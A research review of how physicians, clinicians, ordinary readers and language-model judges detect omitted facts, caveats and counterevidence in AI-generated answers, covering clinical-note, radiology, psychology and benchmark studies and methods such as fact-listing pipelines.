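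According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, at least 65% of the physicians missed each flaw, and only five flagged the ketoacidosis omission. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports an average miss rate of 66.6%. If 15 physicians missed the ketoacidosis omission, that average implies that about 13 missed each of the other flaws. This is consistent with the range of 13 to 15 in a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service.

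By these counts, the physicians caught about 30% of the omissions and 35% of the commission errors. The similar rates are evidence against the idea that people have particular trouble noticing omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites the result as a sign that this trouble is characteristic of machine judges, but treats the comparison as only indicative because the tasks differ.

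The evidence is thin, though. Even if the physicians' 80 decisions were independent, the five-point difference would have a margin of error of about 20 points either way. There were also only two flaws of each kind, and they weren't equally serious. A typo is easy to skim past and may do no harm, while a child with ketoacidosis needs emergency treatment. If physicians miss both kinds of flaw about equally often, they may well be worse at noticing an omission than a commission error of the same importance.

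These two omissions were probably easier to notice than most. The reply about the child gave general advice on stomach viruses, so a physician who recognised the symptoms in the original message could see that the explanation was wrong. Ibuprofen answer A contains no similar clue that a warning about kidney disease is missing.

In Biro and colleagues' study, 35% to 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people), depending on the flaw, sent the reply without any changes. At least 13 missed each flaw, so at least four must have edited the reply and still left the flaw in. We therefore can't assume that someone who corrected an answer found its gaps.

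### Clinicians with the source in front of them

Omissions should be easier to find when the rater can compare the text with its source. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave three clinicians summaries written by a language model, along with the original documents, which were either transcripts of doctor-patient conversations or hospital records. The clinicians highlighted each sentence in the source that they considered important but missing from the summary.

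Three clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions on average in the 38 reviews they did without software assistance. One found 70%, another 63% and the third only 20%. The reviews took about 11 minutes each, so the misses weren't simply the result of a quick glance.

Even 50% may overstate how well the clinicians notice omissions. They highlighted about 33 sentences per review, and only 15% of those matched an omission on the answer key. The conversations in the full collection averaged 52 sentences and the hospital records 115, so with this mix of documents, 33 highlights would cover a little over a third of a typical source. Highlighting that many sentences at random would find a little over a third of the omissions. This estimate is rough because it uses averages for the whole collections instead of the documents in the experiment, but it suggests that the clinicians beat chance by a fairly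 modest margin.

The other possibility is that the answer key was too narrow and many of the "wrong" highlights were reasonable. GPT-5, a language model, compiled the key, using a human-written summary of each document as a guide to what mattered. The three clinicians were also co-authors of the paper. Bedi and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and because there were only three readers, with results ranging from 20% to 70%, the average is weak evidence about clinicians in general.

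### Missing according to whom?

A miss rate depends on who decides what counts as an omission. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians separately reviewed 250 possible omissions that software had found in 25 hospital summaries. At least one clinician considered 141 of these clinically meaningful, but both did so for only 71.

Those figures imply that each clinician accepted 106 omissions on average and agreed with about two-thirds of the ones the other accepted. If one clinician's choices had been the answer key, the other would have missed about a third of the omissions despite being shown every one. Agreement was lower on 250 candidates from a different program. At least one clinician accepted 83 of those and both accepted 17, so each agreed with about a third of the other's choices.

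The two clinicians who checked Bedi and colleagues' answer key agreed with each other more closely. Their agreement on whether a sentence was an important omission (an F1 score, where 1 is perfect) was 0.85 for hospital records and 0.72 for conversations. GPT-5's agreement with them was slightly lower, at 0.80 and 0.66. So the three readers may have seen some of the sentences they "missed" and not thought them worth including. The clinician who found only 20% could have been careless or had a different idea of what belongs in a summary.

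A rater can also see a missing fact and underestimate its importance. In a small exercise for *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a physician co-author graded the importance of 24 facts from consultations, with access to the full transcripts. Software had graded ten of these facts as critical and judged them absent from a note. The physician initially agreed that one of the ten was critical, and accepted six after reading the software's reasons.

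One of the facts whose grade the physician raised was a patient's two-day cough. The physician first graded it as peripheral, but the patient also had calf symptoms, and the combination can point to a blood clot in the lungs. The first round of grading took less than eight minutes for all 24 facts, or about 20 seconds each. Some of the change may also be deference to a plausible explanation, and we can't separate that from the effect of quick grading using one person's grades.

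### Radiologists and missing words

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested twelve radiologists on reports with missing words. The radiologists found 61.8% of the omissions on average, with individual results ranging from 42% to 92%. These percentages would fit a set of as few as 12 omissions. If the set was that small, each omission found or missed would change a radiologist's result by about eight percentage points, and part of the wide range would be luck.

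Experience may explain some of the range as well. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* also compares a model with twelve radiologists and probably describes the same experiment. It gives detection rates for errors of all kinds in Chinese emergency reports. Residents, who are still in training, found 51.6% and 53.1% of the errors, while more senior radiologists found between 68.8% and 93.8%.

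*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test by Gertz and colleagues in which radiologists did better. The 200 reports contained omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right. Senior radiologists found 89.3% of the errors, and attending radiologists and residents found 80.0%. These figures combine all four kinds of error, so a reader could score well overall and still miss many of the omissions.

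### Why an open answer is harder to judge

Readers can often spot a missing word from the text alone. If a report on a lung scan says "There is no evidence of in the left lung", any careful reader can see that something has dropped out. But if the report leaves out a whole sentence about a shadow on the lung, the rest still reads well, and readers won't notice the omission unless they look at the scan or already know about the shadow.

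Bedi and colleagues' clinicians faced that second kind of omission, but they had two advantages. They knew they were looking for missing content, and every omission on the key was a sentence in a document they could read. They had to compare two texts and decide which differences mattered.

A person who asks a chatbot about ibuprofen usually doesn't know what the answer should include and has no source to check it against. They would notice a missing warning about kidney disease only if they already knew about the risk, in which case they would have little need for the answer. Without a source to read through, they also can't tell when they have finished looking for omissions.

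The rates of 50% and 62% are therefore probably too high for open answers. They aren't a strict upper limit, since a kidney specialist would spot that gap in seconds, perhaps faster than a clinician could find a missing sentence in a long hospital record. But most readers aren't specialists in the subject they ask about. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment, which comes closest to this setting, caught about three omissions in ten. The patient's message gave them the symptoms, but they had to supply the medical knowledge themselves.

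### Scientists and their own papers

One study seems to suggest the opposite. Ten scientists tested the error schema by Martin-Boyle and colleagues on papers they had written themselves. They knew the source about as well as anyone could, and they raised problems of completeness without being prompted.

This shows that experts care about gaps and can notice some of them. It doesn't show what share they noticed, because nobody had counted the gaps in the answers. Suppose a scientist has the same chance, q, of noticing each gap, independently of the others, and the answers contain n gaps in total. The chance of noticing at least one is

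1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a scientist has only a one-in-five chance of noticing each gap and there are 20 gaps, the chance of raising at least one is 99%. Ten such scientists would probably all complain about incomplete answers, even though each had missed about 16 of the 20 gaps.

Once the scientists in the study had the schema, they also found errors they had overlooked in their unaided review, particularly subtle false statements and faulty citations. These were mostly commission errors, but the scientists may also have missed omissions. A list of error types can remind someone to check a citation in the text, but to find another omission, they would still have to remember what else the paper said.

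*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites three audits of AI-written clinical notes in which human reviewers classed between 54% and 86.3% of the errors they found as omissions. The reviewers therefore noticed some omissions, but the percentages leave out any errors they missed. If they caught half of the omissions and nearly all of the false statements, the true share of omissions would be higher.

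### Do people prefer the more complete answer?

Many evaluations include no question about omissions. Raters choose the better of two answers, and the assumption is that a serious omission will count against an answer. Xu and colleagues (2023) compared the automatic metrics of the time with experts' choices between long answers and found that none of the metrics predicted those choices. According to Martin-Boyle and colleagues, Xu's team argued for judging qualities such as factuality and completeness separately instead of relying on a single score.

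Their data are now part of *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026), a much larger collection of 1.3 million human preferences between pairs of long answers. Jahan and colleagues scored every answer in a sample of 5,074 pairs on nine qualities, mostly with software, and fitted a formula that predicts people's choices from the differences between the scores. The weight for each quality shows how strongly a higher score predicts that people will choose the answer.

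| Quality | Weight |
|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.59 |
| Completeness | 0.41 |
| Conciseness | 0.17 |
| Use of examples | 0.12 |
| Fluency | 0.09 |
| Factuality | 0.05 |
| Specificity | 0.04 |
| Grammar | −0.04 |
| Relevance | −0.31 |

If the weights apply to scores on a five-point scale, people have a 60% chance of preferring an answer that leads by one point on completeness and ties on everything else. With a one-point lead on factuality instead, the chance is only 51%.

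In that result, completeness means only that an answer addresses all the queries in the question. The ibuprofen question contains one query, whether to take the drug for a sore knee, and answers A and B both address it. An answer could leave out every warning and still get full marks for completeness in this sense. In addition, a language model assigned the scores, using a prompt that was about 70% accurate on a separate set of scientific questions.

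The negative weight for relevance is another reason for caution, because people presumably don't dislike relevant answers. Jahan and colleagues suggest that overly detailed answers may score highly on relevance and still lose. The scores may also overlap. When two scores partly measure the same thing, a formula like this can give one too much credit and the other too little, so the exact weight for completeness may not mean much.

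The formula predicts 68% of the choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, so these nine scores leave much of what people prefer unexplained. About 70% of the pairs come from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange rather than careful comparisons. The collection counts a comment as preferred if it appeared later than another and still got a higher score, but the people who voted may not have read both.

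Completeness may also be partly a proxy for length, since longer answers usually cover more and length isn't among the nine qualities. The conciseness measure doesn't rule this out, because it uses vocabulary density rather than word count.

The paper's one relevant comparison covers the pairs where GPT-4o disagreed with people's choices. People had picked the shorter answer in 248 of these pairs and the longer one in 171. So GPT-4o appears to favour long answers more than people do, but people could still favour them somewhat. To tell whether people notice omissions or just prefer longer answers, researchers would need pairs of equal length in which only one answer contains the important fact.

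Comparing two answers can help a rater notice an omission, because one may include a warning that the other lacks. But if both leave out the same warning, even a perfect record of which answer the rater preferred would not show that it was missing.

Overall approval is no more informative. After the session with the flawed replies, 75% of the physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment agreed that the AI drafts were safe to use, although only one physician had corrected all four flaws. Their opinion had some basis, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted flaw, but it doesn't show whether they had noticed what was missing from the other four.

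### Settings without measurements

No study seems to have directly measured how often ordinary readers notice omissions in a long factual answer when they have no source to compare it with, which is how people most often read such answers. Comparable figures also appear to be lacking for law, history and news. Doctors' results may not apply elsewhere, because doctors are trained to look for particular danger signs.

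None of these experiments gives a separate detection rate for missing counterevidence. Both omissions in the patient messages were urgent warnings, arguably the easiest kind for a physician to recognise. A missing trial that contradicts an answer's conclusion could be much harder to notice, because the reader would have to know the trial exists.

According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, there is also no published figure for how often people notice that a fact is partly missing. For example, a note may leave out its main statement of an allergy but mention the allergy in passing under another heading.

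False alarms also need measuring, because a rater who calls every answer incomplete will catch every omission without being able to tell complete answers from incomplete ones. A useful experiment would start with answers that specialists accept as complete, remove one important fact from half of them, and ask readers who have no source to check whether anything important is missing. If 40% of readers flagged the altered answers and 35% flagged the intact ones, most of the apparent detection would be general suspicion.

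## Why do missing caveats and counterevidence escape notice, and what helps?

Reviewers in the medical studies overlooked many gaps, but those studies don't explain why. Psychologists have looked for causes by removing information from a text or diagram and measuring how people's judgements change. None of the experiments below used AI answers, and some are more relevant than others to people who rate such answers.

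### A car that won't start

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people allow for missing parts of a fault tree, a branching chart of the ways something can go wrong. Theirs covered the reasons a car might not start, with six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Students estimated how many failures out of 100 each branch caused. Some saw the full tree, and others saw it with three named branches removed. The instructions warned everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

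Students who saw a shortened tree should have added the missing branches' share to "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports results for these students and a group of professional mechanics. The last column gives the share the "other" branch should have received, based on the estimates of similar people who saw the full tree.

| Participants | Branches removed | Share given to "other" | Share it should have had |
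|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

People assigned most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. For example, the students' estimate for the battery rose from 26% to 43%. In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

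The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because with the same three branches removed, the students moved about 16% of the missing share to "other" and the mechanics moved about 41%. Only 29 mechanics took part, so the difference is uncertain, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully.

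Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations for why people overlook causes missing from a fault tree. The missing causes may not come to mind (availability). People may be unsure where one branch ends and another begins, and so count a missing cause under a branch they can see (ambiguity). Or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility). That trust is often reasonable. Someone who reads a confident, well-organised answer about ibuprofen may assume that it would have mentioned kidney disease if that mattered.

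Ibuprofen answer A contains only one of the four warnings, the one about stomach ulcers. If its readers behaved like the students, they would treat ulcers as most of the risk and think the drug safer than readers of B would. The comparison is inexact because nobody asks readers to divide a drug's risks into percentages. But the students had a branch labelled "all other problems" to remind them that something was missing, and A has no such reminder.

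### Half the arguments

Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, gave people no such reminder at first. They asked 1,261 Americans to read an article about a school whose water supply was drying up and recommend whether it should merge with another school. A control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Everyone else read the neutral point and only one side's three arguments.

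About 88% of those who read only the case for merging recommended it, compared with 55% of the control group and about 23% of those who read only the case for staying separate. Yet people who read half the arguments rated their information just as adequate, and felt just as competent to decide, as the control group did. They were also more confident in their recommendation, scoring 71 out of 100 compared with the control group's 65.

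The adequacy rating measures perceived completeness only indirectly, because it averages five qualities and only one is whether there was enough information. Others, such as relevance and trustworthiness, needn't fall when half the arguments are removed. But Gehlbach and colleagues also asked people whether they understood enough of the key details, and answers averaged about two-thirds of the way up the scale both for people who read half the arguments and for people who read all of them. When asked whether they still had questions, people in every group averaged near the middle. So a reader's sense of having unanswered questions may be a poor guide to whether an answer has gaps.

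This experiment comes closest of these to reading a chatbot's answer without a source. It probably exaggerates the problem for trained raters, who know they are looking for faults and may know the subject, whereas participants could not have known anything about an invented school. Still, it casts doubt on the common rating question of whether an answer contains enough information, because an answer with half the relevant facts may get the same mark as one with all of them.

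### Knowing that one side is missing

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, found that telling people their information is incomplete isn't enough to remedy the problem. They gave students short accounts of legal disputes and asked them to predict how many of 20 jurors had sided with the plaintiff. In one case, a union representative had insisted on talking to employees on the floor of a drug store. The manager had him arrested for trespassing, and he sued for false arrest.

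Brenner and colleagues had some students read the background and only one side's arguments, and told them repeatedly that the jurors had read both sides' arguments. The arguments contained no new facts, and readers could have predicted most of them from the background.

Students who read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, while those who read only the defendant's arguments predicted 9.5. In another experiment, actors delivered longer arguments on video, and the averages were 12.6 and 7.7. The bias was strongest when both sides had persuasive arguments, which is when leaving one out does the most damage.

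Students also gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the true number of votes. Those who had read one side gave slightly narrower ranges than those who had read both (10.4 votes against 11.1), although their predictions were no more accurate. Like Gehlbach and colleagues' participants, they were more confident with less information. Brenner and colleagues suggest that confidence depends mainly on whether the available information is consistent. If so, an answer that omits the counterevidence could be more convincing than one that includes it.

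In the last experiment, every student read one side. Before predicting the vote, half of them had to say whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger. Among students who weren't asked this, predictions differed by 7.1 votes depending on which side they had read, compared with 2.7 among those who were. On average, the students who were asked expected the missing arguments to be only slightly weaker than the ones they had read. Brenner and colleagues conclude that people go wrong mostly because they don't consider the other side carefully, rather than because they think its case is poor.

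This suggests that a general notice such as "this answer may be incomplete" won't much help people who rate AI answers, but that a specific question such as "how strong is the evidence against this conclusion?" might. However, the students could work out the missing arguments from the background. A rater who reads that a food supplement works can't deduce that a large trial found no benefit, so the question can only prompt them to look for such a trial. It could also make raters too sceptical of answers with no serious evidence against them. That problem couldn't arise in the experiment because every dispute had two sides.

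### Summaries that broaden the findings

A missing caveat can be hard to notice because it may have been only a few words, or even the tense of a verb. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the scientific abstracts and articles they summarized.

They looked for three ways of making a finding broader. Suppose a paper reports that 60% of the people in a trial had less knee pain after a treatment. "The treatment relieved knee pain in 60% of patients" stays close to that finding. "The treatment relieves knee pain" is broader in two ways, because it drops the number and uses the present tense, which extends the result beyond the trial. "People with knee pain should have the treatment" turns the finding into a recommendation, which the researchers may have deliberately avoided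 making.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained at least one broad conclusion of this kind. The table gives the number of summaries that contained one, first with a simple summary prompt and then with an added instruction to avoid inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 of 100 | 24 of 100 |
| DeepSeek | 46 of 100 | 87 of 100 |
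| ChatGPT-4o | 65 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 of 100 | 93 of 100 |

Three of these models drew more broad conclusions when instructed to be accurate. Generating text with less randomness cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76% compared with a more typical setting. Both findings concern models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested in 2024 and early 2025. Because the models differed so much, current ones may not behave like any of these four.

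People can summarise research without losing its limits. Peters and Chin-Yee also examined *NEJM Journal Watch*'s expert summaries of medical articles and found that they were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain a broad conclusion. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of the same articles as in the experts'.

A broader statement isn't necessarily false or harmful. The researchers accept that the public wants to know what a result means now, and that simple general statements make science easier to follow. They compared summaries with the original text and didn't judge whether the evidence justified a wider claim. Their figures therefore show how often summaries changed the scope of a finding, but not how often this would have misled a patient.

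### When would a claim checker object?

A strict claim checker, human or machine, accepts a claim only if it follows from the evidence. A lenient one may accept it just because the source discusses the same finding. Strictness helps catch some missing caveats but makes no difference for others, as these invented examples show.

| Source | Answer | Does the answer follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen is suitable for knee pain if you don't take blood thinners. | Ibuprofen is suitable for knee pain. | No |
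| The treatment may relieve knee pain. | The treatment relieves knee pain. | No |
| Ibuprofen can relieve knee pain. It raises the risk of bleeding in people who take blood thinners. | Ibuprofen can relieve knee pain. | Yes |
| Of 40 patients, 12 had less pain and 28 did not. | Some patients had less pain. | Yes |
| The treatment relieved knee pain in a trial of people over 65. | The treatment relieves knee pain. | It depends on the reading |

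Removing "if you don't take blood thinners" or "may" makes a claim stronger than its source, so a strict checker would reject it. In the next two examples, the answer claims less than the source. If two statements are both true, each is true by itself, so even a perfect checker has to accept an answer that repeats the benefit and omits the risk.

The two ibuprofen sources give a patient much the same advice, but one puts the warning in an "if" clause and the other puts it in a separate sentence. That difference alone determines whether a checker would notice that the warning was missing.

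The last example is hard because general statements without a number are vague. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that "children like sweets" could mean some, most or all children. Similarly, a trial of over-65s supports "the treatment relieves knee pain" if the claim is about some people, but isn't enough if it is about people in general. Two careful checkers could give different verdicts unless their instructions specify which reading to use.

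A strict checker also needs the right claim and the right evidence. Software that splits an answer into claims can drop a condition before the check begins, as SAFE did with the gold price. A properly qualified answer can then look too broad. A checker that searches the web can make the opposite error, accepting an overly broad answer because it finds a page that makes the same sweeping statement. Checking against the original study would avoid this, provided the study states its own limits accurately.

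A strict rule can also produce too many warnings. By Peters and Chin-Yee's criteria, 108 of the 200 scientific and medical abstracts in their main collection contained a broad conclusion, so a rule against such conclusions would flag more than half of the scientists' own abstracts. A rater who saw that many warnings might well start to ignore them.

### Writing down the expected content first

People who rate answers can counter some of this by deciding what a good answer should contain before they read one. For the ibuprofen question, a rater might write down "who shouldn't take it, other medicines, dose, alternatives". When they then read A, they would notice that it doesn't mention other medicines and ask why. A rater who starts with A sees only the topics that A mentions, like a student given a shortened fault tree.

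The best evidence for this among these experiments is indirect. Brenner and colleagues' students were much less biased after they briefly considered the missing side, and they only had to tick one of five boxes. The researchers think spelling out the other side's specific arguments might help even more, but they didn't test it. Their experiment measured predictions about jurors, so we can't assume the same size of improvement for omissions in AI answers.

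Raters can't list facts they don't know. But even a rater who has never heard of the kidney risk may write "who shouldn't take it", and that could be enough to make them read the packet. So a short list of questions is probably more useful to a non-specialist than trying to list facts from memory. The experiments with mechanics and other knowledgeable people suggest that specialists will do better but still overlook things.

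A list can also create blind spots. Once a rater has written down four topics, only those topics are in view, which is the situation that misled the students. Adding "anything else important?" at the bottom may not solve the problem, since the students had a nearly identical item and gave it far too little weight. As with any reference list, a good reply that takes a different approach may also lose marks.

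A thorough list can take hours per question, as it did for NIST's assessors. Writing down four topics takes a minute or two, which seems practical for routine rating but gives much less protection against missing an omission. Raters could reuse a longer list for many answers to the same question to reduce the time per answer, but that doesn't help with a question that only one person will ever ask.

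### Comparing two answers

A second answer can supply facts that the rater didn't think of. Anyone who reads answers A and B about ibuprofen side by side will see that only B warns about blood thinners, kidney disease and late pregnancy, even if they know nothing about the drug. They still need to check that the extra warnings are true, because if B had invented one, A would look incomplete for leaving it out.

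After people who had read one side made their recommendation, Gehlbach and colleagues gave half of them a second article with the arguments they had missed, which is close to an ideal second answer. The researchers had expected them to stick more to their first opinion, but about a third changed their recommendation, enough to bring both groups close to the control group's 55% in favour of merging. Average confidence fell from 71 to 67. So people can use missing information well once they have it, even when it contradicts what they have just decided.

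In practice, nobody designs the second answer to fill the gaps in the first. A and B both fail to mention that paracetamol is worth trying first, and neither mentions asthma, so a rater who has only these two answers won't learn about either from the comparison. Suppose the chance that an answer contains a particular warning is p, and answers are independent of one another. If the first answer omits the warning, the chance that at least one of k further answers contains it is

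1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Comparing an answer with others works worst for the facts that models most often leave out. If half of all answers contain a warning, a rater who reads one further answer has a 50% chance of discovering the omission, and a rater who reads four has a 94% chance. If only one answer in ten contains the warning, those chances fall to 10% and 34%, and the rater would need 22 further answers to reach 90%.

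The real chances are probably lower, because answers aren't independent. Two replies from the same model are likely to have the same gaps, and different models can resemble each other too. On FactRBench, GPT-4o covered far fewer of the listed facts when the lists came from Reddit instead of models' answers. The questions also differed, but the result suggests that a page written by a specialist might reveal more than a second chatbot would.

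Asking raters only to pick the better answer also lets them stop as soon as the choice is clear. They might pick one answer for its warnings and never consider whether it is good enough. Asking them to list what each answer lacks would take longer, but it would record the gaps as well as the winner.

### Reading a critique written by a model

A language model can also list an answer's faults for the rater to consider. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) compared raters who had such critiques with raters who worked alone. Those with critiques found more flaws in every type of answer tested. The increase was largest for coverage flaws, which are things an answer leaves out, and only modest for accuracy flaws. Raters with critiques took only slightly longer, mainly because they had more to write.

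That is more direct evidence than the psychological experiments provide, since these people were judging answers and looking for gaps. It also makes sense that critiques would help most with omissions, because raters can reread a suspicious sentence on their own but need something outside the answer to suggest a missing fact.

Raters reported more flaws at every level of severity, but the increase was biggest for minor ones. For example, a critique of ibuprofen answer B might include the complaint that the answer doesn't explain what an NSAID is. A rater could fairly record that flaw, but it hardly matters to someone with a sore knee. A count of flaws gives it as much weight as a missing warning about blood thinners.

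Raters also gave answers lower scores when shown critiques. The researchers think the extra flaws changed the raters' sense of quality. The scores may well have become more accurate, but a long list of complaints could also make a sound answer look worse than it is. Giving raters critiques of complete answers would help separate these effects.

Raters edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used. Most of the critiques may have been good enough to use unchanged, or raters may have accepted them too readily. The physician who regraded missing facts may also have accepted the software's reasons too readily.

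Model critiques may also narrow raters' attention. Assisted raters used roughly as many model critiques as unassisted raters found in total, and these made up most of the critiques they reported, so they wrote fewer from scratch than unassisted raters did. This could be harmless if the model listed flaws they would have found anyway. But some raters may have stopped looking once they had a list, which would make them less likely to notice a gap that the model missed.

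Those gaps are also worrying because the researchers trained the critique model on the work of the same pool of raters, an approach they describe as using models to help the raters be more careful. Such a model can remind people of faults they would recognise but sometimes overlook, but it is less likely to alert them to a kind of omission that none of them had ever reported. The 2022 model is now far out of date, and current models can draw on much more medical knowledge, but a critique model that shares its training with the model it is criticising may still miss the same things.

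These aids probably work better in some orders than in others. A rater who reads a critique first will find it hard to write an independent list of expected content. If raters write the list, read the answer and record the gaps before opening the critique, they keep whatever they would have noticed alone and can still add what the model suggests. Researchers could then count how many real and false omissions the critique added to the raters' own findings. This order takes longer than starting with the critique, and nobody in these studies tested whether it is worth the extra time.

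## Can language-model judges find omissions?

A critique written by a language model can alert a rater to an omission only if the model detected it. How hard an omission is to detect depends on whether the model can compare the answer with a complete version of the text, a source such as a transcript, or only its own knowledge.

### Missing lines in a poem

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) removed about a tenth of the lines or numbers from poems, number sequences and code changes. They gave 14 models both the original and the shortened version and asked each model to list what was missing. A simple program that compares two files could have done this. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 71%, and GPT-4o scored 42%. No model scored above 40% on code changes.

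The three models tested spotted extra lines much more easily than missing ones. All three scored about 99.5% when stray text from Harry Potter was inserted into the poems, but they scored 74%, 33% and 30% when lines were missing.

Fu and colleagues think the cause may be attention, the mechanism by which these models weigh the other words in a text as they produce each new one. A model can attend to an inserted line but not to a missing one, which has no position in the text. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" at every gap. The three models' average scores rose from 67% to 83%, 40% to 62%, and 36% to 52%.

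That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a marker also shows the model where to look, which would help whatever caused the mistakes. The models still made many mistakes when every gap was marked, so difficulty attending to gaps can't be the only cause.

The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a problem for judging answers that may omit only one warning. The scoring may explain part of this, since a few false reports lower F1 more when there are few real omissions.

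These models are from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do far better. But Fu and colleagues say that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can notice a missing reasoning step or piece of evidence.

### Five hundred pairs of clinical notes

Someone judging a real answer doesn't have a complete version of it, but they may have its source. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, from August 2026, tests judges on notes of doctor-patient conversations, with the transcript as the source. The researchers work at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI.

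They created 500 pairs of notes, each containing a complete note and a copy with one change. The change is an omission in 298 pairs and an added or altered statement in the other 202. None of the conversations involved real patients.

The researchers first needed notes they could treat as complete. A model compared 98 clinician-written notes with their transcripts and found at least one important discrepancy in every note, though some of the notes were brief by design. The researchers therefore had a model list the facts in each transcript without seeing a note, used other model calls to check the list, and had a model repair the clinician's note to match it. For conversations that already had fact lists written by people, the model's lists included 646 of 650 facts.

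Facts were hard to remove because 32% of them appeared more than once in a note. For most of the omissions, software located every place where a note stated the fact and deleted the relevant words. Models from two families then checked that the fact was gone, that nothing else had been removed, and that the note still read naturally. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely passed, and the researchers discarded the rest.

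They also deliberately left traces of the fact in some notes. Of the 293 omissions in the main analysis, 150 were complete, 86 left a fragment, and 57 left the fact stated elsewhere in the note.

### Eight ways to ask

The researchers then built eight judges from one GPT-family model by varying three things. Some judges checked only whether the transcript supported the note (faithfulness), while others also checked whether anything important was missing (completeness). Some answered yes or no, while others gave a score from 0 to 10. Some answered once, while others answered eight times and had their answers combined.

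Their main measure, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed note below the complete one, counting ties as half. For example, one judge scored the note with the omission lower in 27% of pairs and scored the two notes equally in 63%, so its paired discrimination was 0.27 + 0.63/2, or about 0.585. Random guessing would give 0.50.

The first two columns of figures below show paired discrimination, and the last two show how often each judge flagged a single note as faulty.

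| Judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Added or altered | Omissions | Flags notes with an omission | Flags complete notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 1 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Both | Yes/no | 1 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
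| Both | Yes/no | 8 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Both | Score | 1 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Both | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

All eight judges were good at detecting added or altered statements and poor at detecting omissions. Paired discrimination also overstates the judges' ability, since in practice there is no complete version of the note to compare with. None of the judges was usable on single notes.

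Asking the judges about completeness mostly made them flag more notes, whether or not anything was missing. The yes/no judge flagged 40% of notes with omissions, up from 10%, but it also flagged 32% of notes without omissions, up from 9%. If half of all notes had an omission, only 56% of its flags would be right.

Repeated votes didn't help much either. Taking eight votes from the best judge instead of one reduced the number of tied scores and raised its paired discrimination from 0.59 to 0.63. Combining votes smooths out random variation, but it won't reveal a fact that the judge overlooks every time.

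The researchers also reworded the prompt for the judge in Composo's own product, which contained the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line made almost no difference. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions doubled detection from 13% to 26% and left the false-alarm rate at 12%. Last, they used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt based on the judge's mistakes. Its best rewrite of the strongest judge's prompt improved paired discrimination by only 0.004 on notes that GEPA hadn't used.

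*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* proposes that judges miss omissions because the question "is anything missing?" gives them nothing to look up, just as an omission gives a claim checker no claim to check. According to the paper, DeLucia and colleagues (2026) found something similar when models judged the completeness of medical chatbots' replies. Better prompts changed how often the judges objected more than they improved the judges' ability to tell complete replies from incomplete ones.

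### List the facts, then check each one

Two methods did better, and both turn the open question into a series of small ones. The first is a pipeline of separate steps:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, about 39 on average.
2. A second step removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. A judge decides whether each fact is in the note.
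4. The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The pipeline flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. When the omitted fact was critical, it flagged 39.7%.

The other method is a single prompt written by an early GEPA run. It tells the judge to list the transcript's facts and then look for each one in the note. It performed poorly at first because the judge had no room to work through a list before answering. With a large reasoning allowance and a rule to flag any note scoring below 10 out of 10, the judge flagged 36.9% of notes with omissions and 6.2% of complete ones, based on the majority verdict of three runs. Single runs flagged slightly more of the notes with omissions, and up to 9.8% of the complete ones.

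The prompt costs about a tenth as much per note as the pipeline, but it returns only a score. The pipeline identifies the missing fact, so a clinician can check one item instead of rereading the whole note.

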